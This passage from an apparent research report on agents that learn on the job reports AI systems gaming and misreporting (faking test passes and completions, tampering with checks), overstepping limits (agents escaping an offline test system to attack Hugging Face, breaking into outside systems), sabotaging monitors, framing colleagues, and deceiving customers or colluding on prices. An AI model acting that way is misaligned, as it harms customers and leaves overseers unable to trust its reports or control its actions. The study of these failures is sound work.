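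This is a strong reason not to rely on flags that the agent sets itself. A company might ask its agent to tick a box to confirm that it finished the job legitimately, but a model that cheated may tick the box sincerely because it regards the shortcut as allowed. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The large gap in cheating rates between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and its Gemini 4 models is consistent with that.

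Evidence from real work is much weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well in the same period, so they show what kinds of faking users notice but not how common faking is.

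One serious incident began with a completion check. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from a test system that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

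All of these tests measured models whose weights were frozen, so they show how often an agent might cheat at the start but not how that would change if it trained on completion flags at work. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks and handles 10,000 a day produces 80 fake completions a day, and if the check misses half, training rewards 40 of them. Most honest work on easy tasks passes anyway, so rewarding it changes little. On tasks where honest attempts usually fail, a fake that passes gets a reward that most other attempts don't, so cheating would probably increase there first.

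### Does learning to cheat lead to other misconduct?

An agent that learns to fake tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported this effect. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, through either its prompt or extra training documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real products. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds.

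One possible explanation is that training a model to cheat also changes how it represents itself. Human-written text links cheating with other dishonesty, so the model may start to behave like the sort of character who cheats. If so, the damage depends on how the model interprets its behaviour. A model that treats the trick as permitted might not change in other ways, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting, one of the proposed safeguards.

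Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with models and software that anyone can inspect. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and two of GPT-OSS, from OpenAI. In one version, the prompt described the three tricks and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers about the tricks, and the prompt didn't mention the tricks. Passing the tests then earned four times as much reward as formatting the answer correctly.

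When the prompt included the tricks, all four models learned to use them under most training settings, even though they had been asked not to. When the models had only the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misconduct was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues gave the trained models six tests and had another model judge the answers strictly, counting only clear cases such as deliberate harm or seeking power. These are the results for the four runs that learned to cheat from the documents:

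| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the effect comes from one test, framing a colleague, which contributes almost 11 of the 12.8 points in the first row (65 ÷ 6). A model that frames a colleague 65% of the time is alarming, but it isn't generally malicious if it behaves well nearly everywhere else.

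The effect looks even smaller beside comparison models, which Golechha and colleagues trained in the same way but with the tricks disabled. The smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misconduct, which makes it less certain that cheating caused the high score in the first row. The increase was clear for the larger Olmo model. In another version, which accidentally combined the documents and the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, but its misconduct score fell.

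Part of the effect may have come from reading about cheating rather than from earning reward for it. In two of the four models, misconduct rose after they read the invented articles and before any reinforcement learning, a rise Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Golechha and colleagues also had no access to Claude or to Anthropic's training environments, and their tasks were all programming contests. Their results show that the spread isn't automatic, but they don't show whether it is typical of the most capable models.

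An earlier experiment suggests that misconduct may spread mainly to closely related behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, in a way that let it learn to cheat on coding tasks. The model scored 0% on the main test for misalignment. But as training went on, it became more deceptive about its use of tools and more willing to sabotage oversight, while both tendencies declined in a comparison model. An employer would probably care more about these changes than about villainous answers to general questions, because an agent that has learned to fake a passed test and then starts to misreport which tools it ran is harder to supervise on every task.

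Later work has not settled the question. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. The next month, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. It said that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment that severe, that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misconduct.

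Even an occasional effect of this kind is a serious problem for an agent that keeps learning, because it can develop after the agent is released. A developer that finishes training a model before release can test the final version and hold it back. But an agent that keeps training on closed tickets may pass every test in January and learn to fake resolutions in March. If the habit spreads, the first signs could appear in a different job, such as handling personnel records, where nobody would connect them with the help desk. To catch this, the company would have to repeat its tests for misconduct on each new checkpoint, in areas unrelated to the work the agent was learning from.

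Agents that learn through memory face a similar risk, even though their weights don't change. In Vaid's experiments, agents could see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Agents that rarely cheated on their own did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their earlier record had been empty. A memory that keeps high-scoring attempts, like the one in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, would store a cheat as an example whenever one got past the check.

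Catching a fake may not stop agents from copying it. When Vaid showed agents an example of a cheat and changed only its label, most copied it even when it was marked as rejected. A company that stores caught fakes as warnings could be showing its agents how to cheat. It would be safer to delete the attempt and keep a note of the rule it broke.

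## What goes wrong when the reward is a business metric?

An agent can close a ticket by faking a resolution, but that brings in no money. A company can therefore rule out many fakes by rewarding the agent for commercial results, such as sales, clicks, retention or a lower cost per case. Companies already record these figures, often in systems the agent can't edit. The figures are also close to what the company wants from the agent.

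A business metric can fail in two ways. The agent can corrupt the metric, raising the number without helping the business, for example by entering orders that nobody placed. Or it can truly raise the metric by harming someone, for example by selling a customer insurance that doesn't cover them. An auditor who compares orders with payments will find the fake orders but not the harmful insurance sale, because the customer did pay for the insurance.

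*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for falsification and other rule-breaking in 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in healthcare and drug trials. In one version of each scenario, the agent is told to get a particular result, such as statistical significance. In the other, it is told only what depends on the result, for instance that passing a checking script makes acceptance likely. An agent learning from a metric is in a situation more like the second, since nobody orders it to cheat.

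### Paying for one task out of two

Economists first studied this problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina cheated by giving pupils the answers. But a teacher can also raise scores without cheating, by no longer teaching what the test leaves out, such as curiosity and writing.

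In the model, the worker divides effort among tasks. The employer gets a noisy measurement of some tasks and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on what it measures. The worker chooses the division that gives the best pay for the effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a commission, and will divide it as the employer asks.

Suppose a shop assistant will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage. The shop's till records sales, but the shop has no record of honest advice. Suppose also that the day's work is worth $100 × √(hours selling × hours advising) to the shop in the long run, so neither task is worth anything without the other.

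| Pay | Hours selling | Hours advising | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | $400 |
| Wage plus commission on sales | 10 | 0 | $0 |

With the commission, the assistant works longer and spends two and a half times as many hours selling. But an hour of advice is as tiring as an hour of selling and earns nothing extra, so the assistant stops giving advice, and the shop loses everything it cares about. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, as advice is here, and effort moves freely between the tasks, the best commission is zero.

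The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly. If the employer can measure selling exactly, the best commission per hour of selling is:

value of an hour's selling − (hours of advice lost per extra hour of selling × value of an hour's advice)

If selling is worth $50 an hour, advice is worth $80, and each extra hour of selling takes away half an hour of advice, the best commission is 50 − 0.5 × 80 = $10 an hour. If it takes away a full hour, the result is −$30, so the shop shouldn't reward selling at all. Measurement noise reduces a positive commission further.

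A language model doesn't get tired or draw a wage, so the multitask model of the shop assistant fits it only loosely. But a sales message has limited room, and three sentences about tonight's discount leave less space for the gaps in the warranty. The assistant's willingness to give advice without being paid for it also roughly corresponds to the careful habits a language model learns before release, and training on sales can erode those habits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes learning on the job as a further stage of training whose objective is doing well at the job, and compares its effect to that of billable hours on people's honesty about their time. That is only an analogy, but the multitask model gives a reason to take it seriously.

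Holmstrom and Milgrom also use the model to explain why managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales. A franchisee owns the restaurant's future value, so they have a reason to protect it. An AI agent has no such stake in the customers' goodwill, so it is more like the salaried manager, who should have weak incentives according to the theory.

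### Clicks as a reward at Facebook

Meta has tried a business metric as a reward on a large scale. It offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the tool's model to write text that attracts clicks.

Meta started with old tests in which advertisers had run several human-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience. In each pair of texts, one had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. Meta used about seven million pairs to train a reward model to predict which text had the higher rate. Meta then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write text that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for length and for differing too much from the original model.

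In early 2024, Meta ran a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 American advertisers. Some got the new model, and the rest got one trained only to imitate good ads. Advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from under 1% to about 13% for that increase, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. They also created more variations of their ads, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, which suggests that they liked its suggestions.

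Clicks are themselves a proxy for purchases, which Jiang and colleagues say are the real goal but too rare and noisy to train on. Their main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads, but not what people bought or whether the ads were accurate. The extra clicks could come from clearer writing or from bigger promises. But advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so a careful advertiser could reject a false claim.

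The training also produced some reward hacking. After a certain point, the reward model's scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose a checkpoint, the team scored the text with a second reward model trained on different data and had people compare some samples. They had time for these checks because they trained in a single round on past data. An agent that learned from live clicks would need the same checks at every update.

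Jiang and colleagues suggest extending the method to customer support, using resolution rates or response times as the reward. That would introduce all the problems of deciding when a case is resolved.

### Winning over a simulated audience

Meta's test does not show whether a model that learns to sell also learns to mislead. El and Zou (2025) measured this in simulation in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies.

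For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, the audience chose between them, and the model trained on the chosen message. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for false claims and other harms. The table gives the results for the second method.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
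|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it changed the death toll of a real bombing from 78 to 80.

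Some of these increases are so small that they could easily be chance. Among 1,024 sales pitches, Qwen's false claims rose from about 9 to 13 and Llama's from about 23 to 27. The rise in Qwen's false posts, from about 17 to 49, is much less likely to be chance, but Llama's fell from about 80 to 57 on the same task.

The paper's abstract summarizes the results more dramatically, as a "6.3% increase in sales" alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Nobody bought anything in the experiment, and the 6.3% means that trained Llama won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained version. The 14.0% comes from the other training method.

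El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. False sales claims rose again, by 18% on average, and populism rose by 19%. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So the damage depends on who does the judging, as it did with approval signals.

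The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But false claims can explain little of that gain, because GPT-4o found them in only 2.6% of the pitches. A company that checked for false pitches could probably remove them and keep most of the extra sales. OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked training on El and Zou's election data, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

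### Lying for the company, and lying for a better price

Research from 2026 is mixed on whether profit makes agents less honest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests a situation like the broken kettle, except that the agent knows what the company owes. A customer-service agent gets the company's policy, the customer's record and a private business objective that favours refusing. Its instructions don't mention lying. Before the conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the policy requires. A later denial counts as a lie only if the model got that answer right.

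Of the 18 models tested, some rarely lied under this pressure, while others lied in several of the eight kinds of business. When the benchmark was then used for training, rewarding honesty significantly reduced lying, but no reward that favoured the company increased it beyond noise. This is good evidence that a commercial reward doesn't always make an agent lie. A possible explanation is that training has few lies to reinforce when a model seldom denies a written entitlement.

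*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports a different result for bargaining. Pairs of agents haggled over goods such as rice and table salt, each with a price limit it shouldn't go beyond. If the buyer will pay up to $2 and the seller will accept as little as $1, then at a price of $1.60 the seller gains 60 cents and the buyer gains 40.

Even before any training, five models misled each other when one side knew more. A judge model rated the better-informed agent's honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 out of 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. The better-informed agent still usually got the smaller share. Reinforcement learning that rewarded each agent for its own gain then made the agents better at bargaining and less honest.

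When both sides trained together, prices moved in the seller's favour and the combined gain fell below that of the untrained agents. The price of a deal doesn't affect the combined gain in this game, so the loss must come from negotiations that ended without a deal. This happened even though each agent was trained on its profit, which accurately measured its own gain.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Lying about a refund policy means contradicting a written fact that the model has just confirmed, whereas bluffing about one's limit is common in haggling, and a model will have seen plenty of it in human writing. An agent that negotiates with suppliers may therefore be more likely to pick up dishonest habits than one that processes refunds.

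### Agents told to make a profit

Other tests have an agent run a whole business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which an agent operates a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them hostile. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals, partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent steered competitors to expensive suppliers.

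Claude Opus 5 later set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

In these tests, the agent's instructions tell it to make a profit, but its weights don't change. Willison's *Project Vend* records the same setup in an earlier trial with a real office shop, where Claude's task was to "generate profits". So the tests show which tactics a model already tries when told to make money. If the model were also trained on the final balance, any of those tactics that raised it would become more common. Failing to pay refunds is especially likely to be one of them, because it improves the balance at once and the simulated customer's anger may never affect the accounts.

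Agents can also make money at customers' expense through pricing. In the simulated market of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the competitive price is $1.47 and a monopoly would charge $1.93. Agents told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average to $1.90 but lowered profits. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes related experiments in which agents' written reasoning included concerns about price wars, and small changes to the prompt greatly affected prices.

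High prices don't prove that the agents have formed a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that cartel members must punish anyone who undercuts them, but that agents may charge too much because they misread the market. The distinction matters to a regulator choosing a remedy, but customers pay the higher price either way, and the firm's accounts would correctly show high profits.

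### Raising the score by changing the users

Recommender systems, which choose the articles, videos or products that a person sees, were learning from clicks long before language-model agents existed. Researchers studying these systems have identified another way to raise a metric, by changing the people whose behavior it measures.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it learns to predict better or because its users become easier to predict. A news service that promotes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. It may also change the readers who stay, since people find a false story more believable when they have seen it before.

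Krueger and colleagues built both effects into a simulation. When an article appeared in the top position, the type of user who saw it became more interested in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the article interested them. Some drift was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether the training method could make it worse.

The basic recommender learned only from immediate clicks. A second version added an outer loop that ran 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Accuracy improved faster with the outer loop, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those in the outer loop had changed their users more than equally accurate ones outside it. Nobody had altered the reward,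 but the outer loop copied recommenders that had happened to make their users predictable, because they scored well on accuracy.

Companies may run such an outer loop without realising it. Suppose a company trains its agent only on immediate reactions, then keeps whichever of several checkpoints retains the most users over a month. Users' later behaviour then affects which checkpoint is kept, even though it affects none of the individual updates. This selection could favour a checkpoint that makes users more dependent, or one that flatters them, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to a flattering chatbot.

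Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to change users by rotating recommenders between groups of users, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in two very simple test problems but failed in the recommender simulation. The study is a toy model with assumed effects on users. It shows how selection can reward recommenders for changing people, but it doesn't measure how much real recommenders have done so.

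### How many customers does it take to learn?

Even when a business metric is honest and harmless, an agent may see too few customers to learn much from it. Suppose a new version of a sales agent raises the share of customers who buy from 5.0% to 5.5%, which most shops would be delighted with. A common rule of thumb for the number of customers that each version must serve before a test is likely to detect the difference is:

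16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the starting rate and d is the difference. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.005, the formula gives 16 × 0.0475 / 0.000025 = 30,400 customers per version, or about 61,000 in total. An agent that serves 100 customers a day would need 20 months to reach that number. Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many customers.

Training can work without proof that each update is an improvement, since many small steps in roughly the right direction add up. But the data is just as noisy. Each customer either buys or doesn't, and the standard deviation of that outcome is about 0.22, some 44 times the improvement of 0.005, so most of what an agent learned from a few hundred customers would be luck.

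Noise is a problem even at Facebook's scale. Meta used only texts with at least 2,000 views. If two texts with true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% each get 2,000 views, the worse one will come out ahead about 36% of the time. This may partly explain why the reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs. Meta had seven million pairs to make up for the weak signal, but a single agent at one firm will never have that many.

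It is also hard to tell which of an agent's actions improved the metric. Meta could credit the text for a difference in clicks because the two ads were otherwise identical. A company can similarly assign customers at random to two versions of its agent, but this shows which version sells more, not which sentence or decision made the sale. The problem grows with the size of the job. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), where agents run firms in a simulated coffee supply chain, a single run involves hundreds to thousands of actions per firm, and the year's profit is one number for all of them.

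Business metrics can also arrive late. Cursor's Composer can get a new checkpoint every five hours. If an agent changed that often, a 30-day retention figure would arrive 144 checkpoints after the conversations it covers, and much of what it measured might no longer be true of the agent.

A company can learn faster by rewarding a more frequent event, as Meta did when it used clicks instead of purchases. If one click in 30 leads to a purchase, detecting the same percentage improvement in purchases takes about 30 times as many views. The need for data therefore gives companies a reason to replace the results they care about most with the ones that are easiest to raise without helping anyone. Pooling data from many firms avoids that trade-off, but the agent then learns what sells on average and loses some of the local knowledge that was a main argument for learning on the job.

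### What business metrics do well

Business metrics have an advantage over opinions because a payment doesn't depend on how the agent describes its own work. A sales figure would not have counted the polite goodbyes that misled the agents in Kongsilp's simulated shop. Firms also have staff who match orders to payments and investigate numbers that look wrong, and these staff are more likely to notice a corrupted sales figure than a flattering conversation.

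If the company waits, those checks can also make the metric reflect some of the harm to customers. The company might count a sale only after the return period has ended, and subtract refunds, complaints and the cost of repeat contacts. The sale to the misled insurance customer would still count as a success until the customer made a claim, perhaps years later. Waiting longer makes the metric more accurate but slows the agent's learning.

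Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests two other responses. One is to restrict what the worker may do when the result is hard to measure, since rules can partly replace incentives. For example, a sales agent without permission to change the refund policy can't increase its reward by tightening it.

The other is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. With human staff this may mean hiring someone, but a second agent is cheap to run. A company could train one agent on sales and have another, which never trains on revenue, handle advice and refunds. The selling agent could still mislead people, but the agent that handles their complaints would not be rewarded for ignoring them.

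## Can an agent grade its own work?

An agent can grade itself within seconds on every task with little extra computing, so self-grading is the most plentiful source of reward. But the grader may share the misunderstanding that caused a mistake.

Most experiments on self-grading use mathematics questions. The model trains on its own grades without seeing the correct answers, which the researchers use to check how accurate those grades are.

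### Scores, votes and confidence

A model can score its own work against a written standard. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave this method its name. The model answers a request several times, then scores each answer. Training makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the updated model writes and judges the next round. After three rounds, Meta's Llama 2 70B beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Another language model judges that leaderboard, so the two judges may just favor similar answers.

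The gains from self-grading soon level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the model improving at answering but not at judging, so it has the model grade its own judgements too. With that addition, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

Agreement among a model's own answers can replace the judge. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question 64 times. Software extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it earn 1, the rest earn 0, and the model trains on 32 of the 64 attempts. The vote adds little computation because reinforcement learning usually samples many attempts anyway. However, the method requires final answers that software can compare, and attempts that change nothing in the world. An agent could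 therefore use it to answer a tax question but not to issue a refund.

The third method rewards confidence. A language model gives a probability to every token it might write next, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) describes several ways to turn these probabilities into a reward. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Another measures how concentrated the probabilities are at each step and takes the average. These rewards need neither a judge nor a vote, but they rely on the model usually being right when it is confident.

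### Large gains without any answers

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, without giving it any answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method lowered its accuracy from 29.1% to 27.7%. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points from majority-vote training across 42 pairings of models and benchmarks.

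The gains from majority-vote training depend on what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that this training raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 54.2% to 70.5%, but raised its score on a set of logic puzzles only from 2.2% to 5.2%.

Part of the improvement is sharpening. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the vote will usually pick the right answer, and training can push that 60% towards 100%. The company could have got the same benefit by letting the original model vote. But Zuo and colleagues' trained models did better with a single answer than the original models did by voting, so they had also learned something that carried over between questions.

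### When the wrong answer has a small lead

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other answers 15% of the time. With enough samples the wrong answer wins the vote and earns the reward. He and colleagues derive what happens to p, the probability of the winning answer, if the training method takes one round to its end:

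new p = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

Here k is larger when the training lets the model move further from its previous version. With k = 2, the probabilities change as follows:

| Rounds | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The average reward is the share of answers that match the vote, so it rises from 0.45 to 0.96 while accuracy falls from 40% to 3%. A company that saw only the reward would think training had gone very well. (Real updates cover only part of the distance in each round, so the change takes longer.)

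The right answer can win the vote by luck, but more sampling makes that less likely here. It beats the wrong answer in roughly 41% of votes with 16 samples, about 33% with 64, and about 4% with 1,000. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for questions with two possible answers, extra samples steady the vote but can't correct a model whose usual answer is wrong. The model generally can't detect this error without outside help, because a decisive wrong majority looks just like a decisive right one.

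The first few votes matter most. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued past that point, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its winning answer. For one model, 113 of the 500 questions had a wrong answer in the lead and the right one second, as in the example, though the researchers considered how close the leading answers were when choosing the questions.

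*RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the most common answer was right less often when fewer samples agreed on it. A company could treat weak agreement as a warning and skip those tasks, but they are also the ones where its agent has the most to learn.

### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how majority-vote training produced such large gains despite wrong votes. Each update combines the effects of many questions on the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. The wrong votes pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the right votes had a direction in common.

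On five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

The errors cancel only when they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, the update kept its direction. When they instead reversed the same share by picking the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update's match with the true direction fell to 0.29 (1 is perfect). When they reversed 31% of the rewards this way, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

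At work, many errors probably follow a rule. A support agent that wrongly treats store credit as a refund will do so for kettles, toasters and shoes, and its samples will agree each time. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when the same questions recur, as they do at a help desk. Even in their favourable setting, training on true answers worked better. On a standard mathematics test, it raised the accuracy of the model's own vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%.

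### From improvement to collapse

Those training runs lasted only 20 updates of 256 questions each, or about 5,100 questions in all. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer, using majority vote to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of about 17,000 difficult problems, 16 at a time. The model's accuracy on other tests roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 updates (6,400 to 9,600 questions) and then collapsed. By the end, it was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Its reward jumped as its accuracy fell, because identical answers always agree.

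He et al. found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-made reward on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and the most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 updates. How the model failed depended on the reward. When the reward was the product of the token probabilities, answers became too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model gets a higher reward for stopping early. Rewards that averaged the model's certainty over the answer led it to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

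Even before any collapse, a model can get worse on many problems without its average score falling. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through majority-vote training of three models. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems the models could initially solve. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse on 54% of one test's problems, but its overall score held steady or rose slightly because it became more reliable on problems it already did well. Qwen3-4B, which started out stronger, got worse on only 0.8% of the same problems.

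Self-grading doesn't always lead to collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. They suspect that a model given a few problems memorises them without changing its general habits. Shafayat and colleagues similarly suggest that a constant supply of new questions pushes the model towards a shortcut that works on all of them. An agent at work gets new tasks every day, so its training is closer to that on the larger sets. It could train briefly on a few tasks and stop, but then it would no longer be learning continuously.

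Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by testing the model on 1% of the problems, for which they had true answers. This works well, but the labels come from outside the model. They also had the original model vote once and kept those answers fixed, which made training more stable and about as effective. But a frozen grader never learns anything about the workplace, which limits its use on the job.

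All these models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may train for longer before collapsing. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by about the 40th update, while a small Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning stayed above 80% reward accuracy throughout. Neither result shows that a frontier model could train on its own votes indefinitely.

### Do models prefer their own work?

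A judge applying a written standard may favour work that resembles its own, even though it can consider the quality of each answer, which a vote does not. In November 2026, Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on tasks drawn from its own research, and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

Nobody trained the models on those preferences, so the tests don't show what such training would do. Wilson and colleagues' analysis gives some reason to worry, because a model's preference for its own style applies to every task, and the resulting error won't cancel out in a large batch. They measured this kind of error for a separate reward model with preferences of its own and for a reward based on confidence. Both moved the weights in a slightly but measurably wrong direction, with matches of 0.98 and 0.97 to the true one.

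Self-preference would also make improvement harder to recognise. If an agent wrote a report more as a skilled human would, its own grader might mark it down. Training would then make such reports rarer, though the agent's average grade could still rise.

### Does self-distillation avoid the problem?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that on-policy self-distillation, which moves what a model learned in a long session into its weights, needs no outside reward. For example, a model with the record of a week at a firm in its context might check the warranty date before offering a refund. Distillation trains the model with an empty context to behave more like the version with the record, so it becomes more likely to check the date in a new session.

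This has two advantages over training on the agent's own grades. The agent has no score to raise, so it gains nothing within a single update by faking success. The method also adjusts the probability of each token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning applies one score to the whole attempt. Patel adds that the comparison becomes less useful after the agent has made an error, because the experienced version would never have been in that position. A proposed fix is to have the experienced version rewrite the attempt from the error onwards.

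But the method assumes that the agent learned the right things from the session. Suppose the agent gave store credit for broken goods all week and the customers thanked it. The experienced version is the same model with only that record added, so it will probably predict that store credit will please customers, and distillation would train that prediction into the model permanently.

Somebody therefore has to decide which sessions to keep, and in Patel's sketch the manager does so with a weekly thumbs-up. If the agent handled 95 refunds well and 5 badly that week, a satisfied manager would approve all 100. That single verdict would then affect the probabilities of a very large number of tokens.

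Over many weeks, this choice works like a reward. Only habits that earn a thumbs-up enter the weights, so the agent drifts towards whatever its users approve of. Kongsilp's simulated customer-service agents trained on conversations selected by approval in much the same way, and most of those selected for the larger agent were failures.

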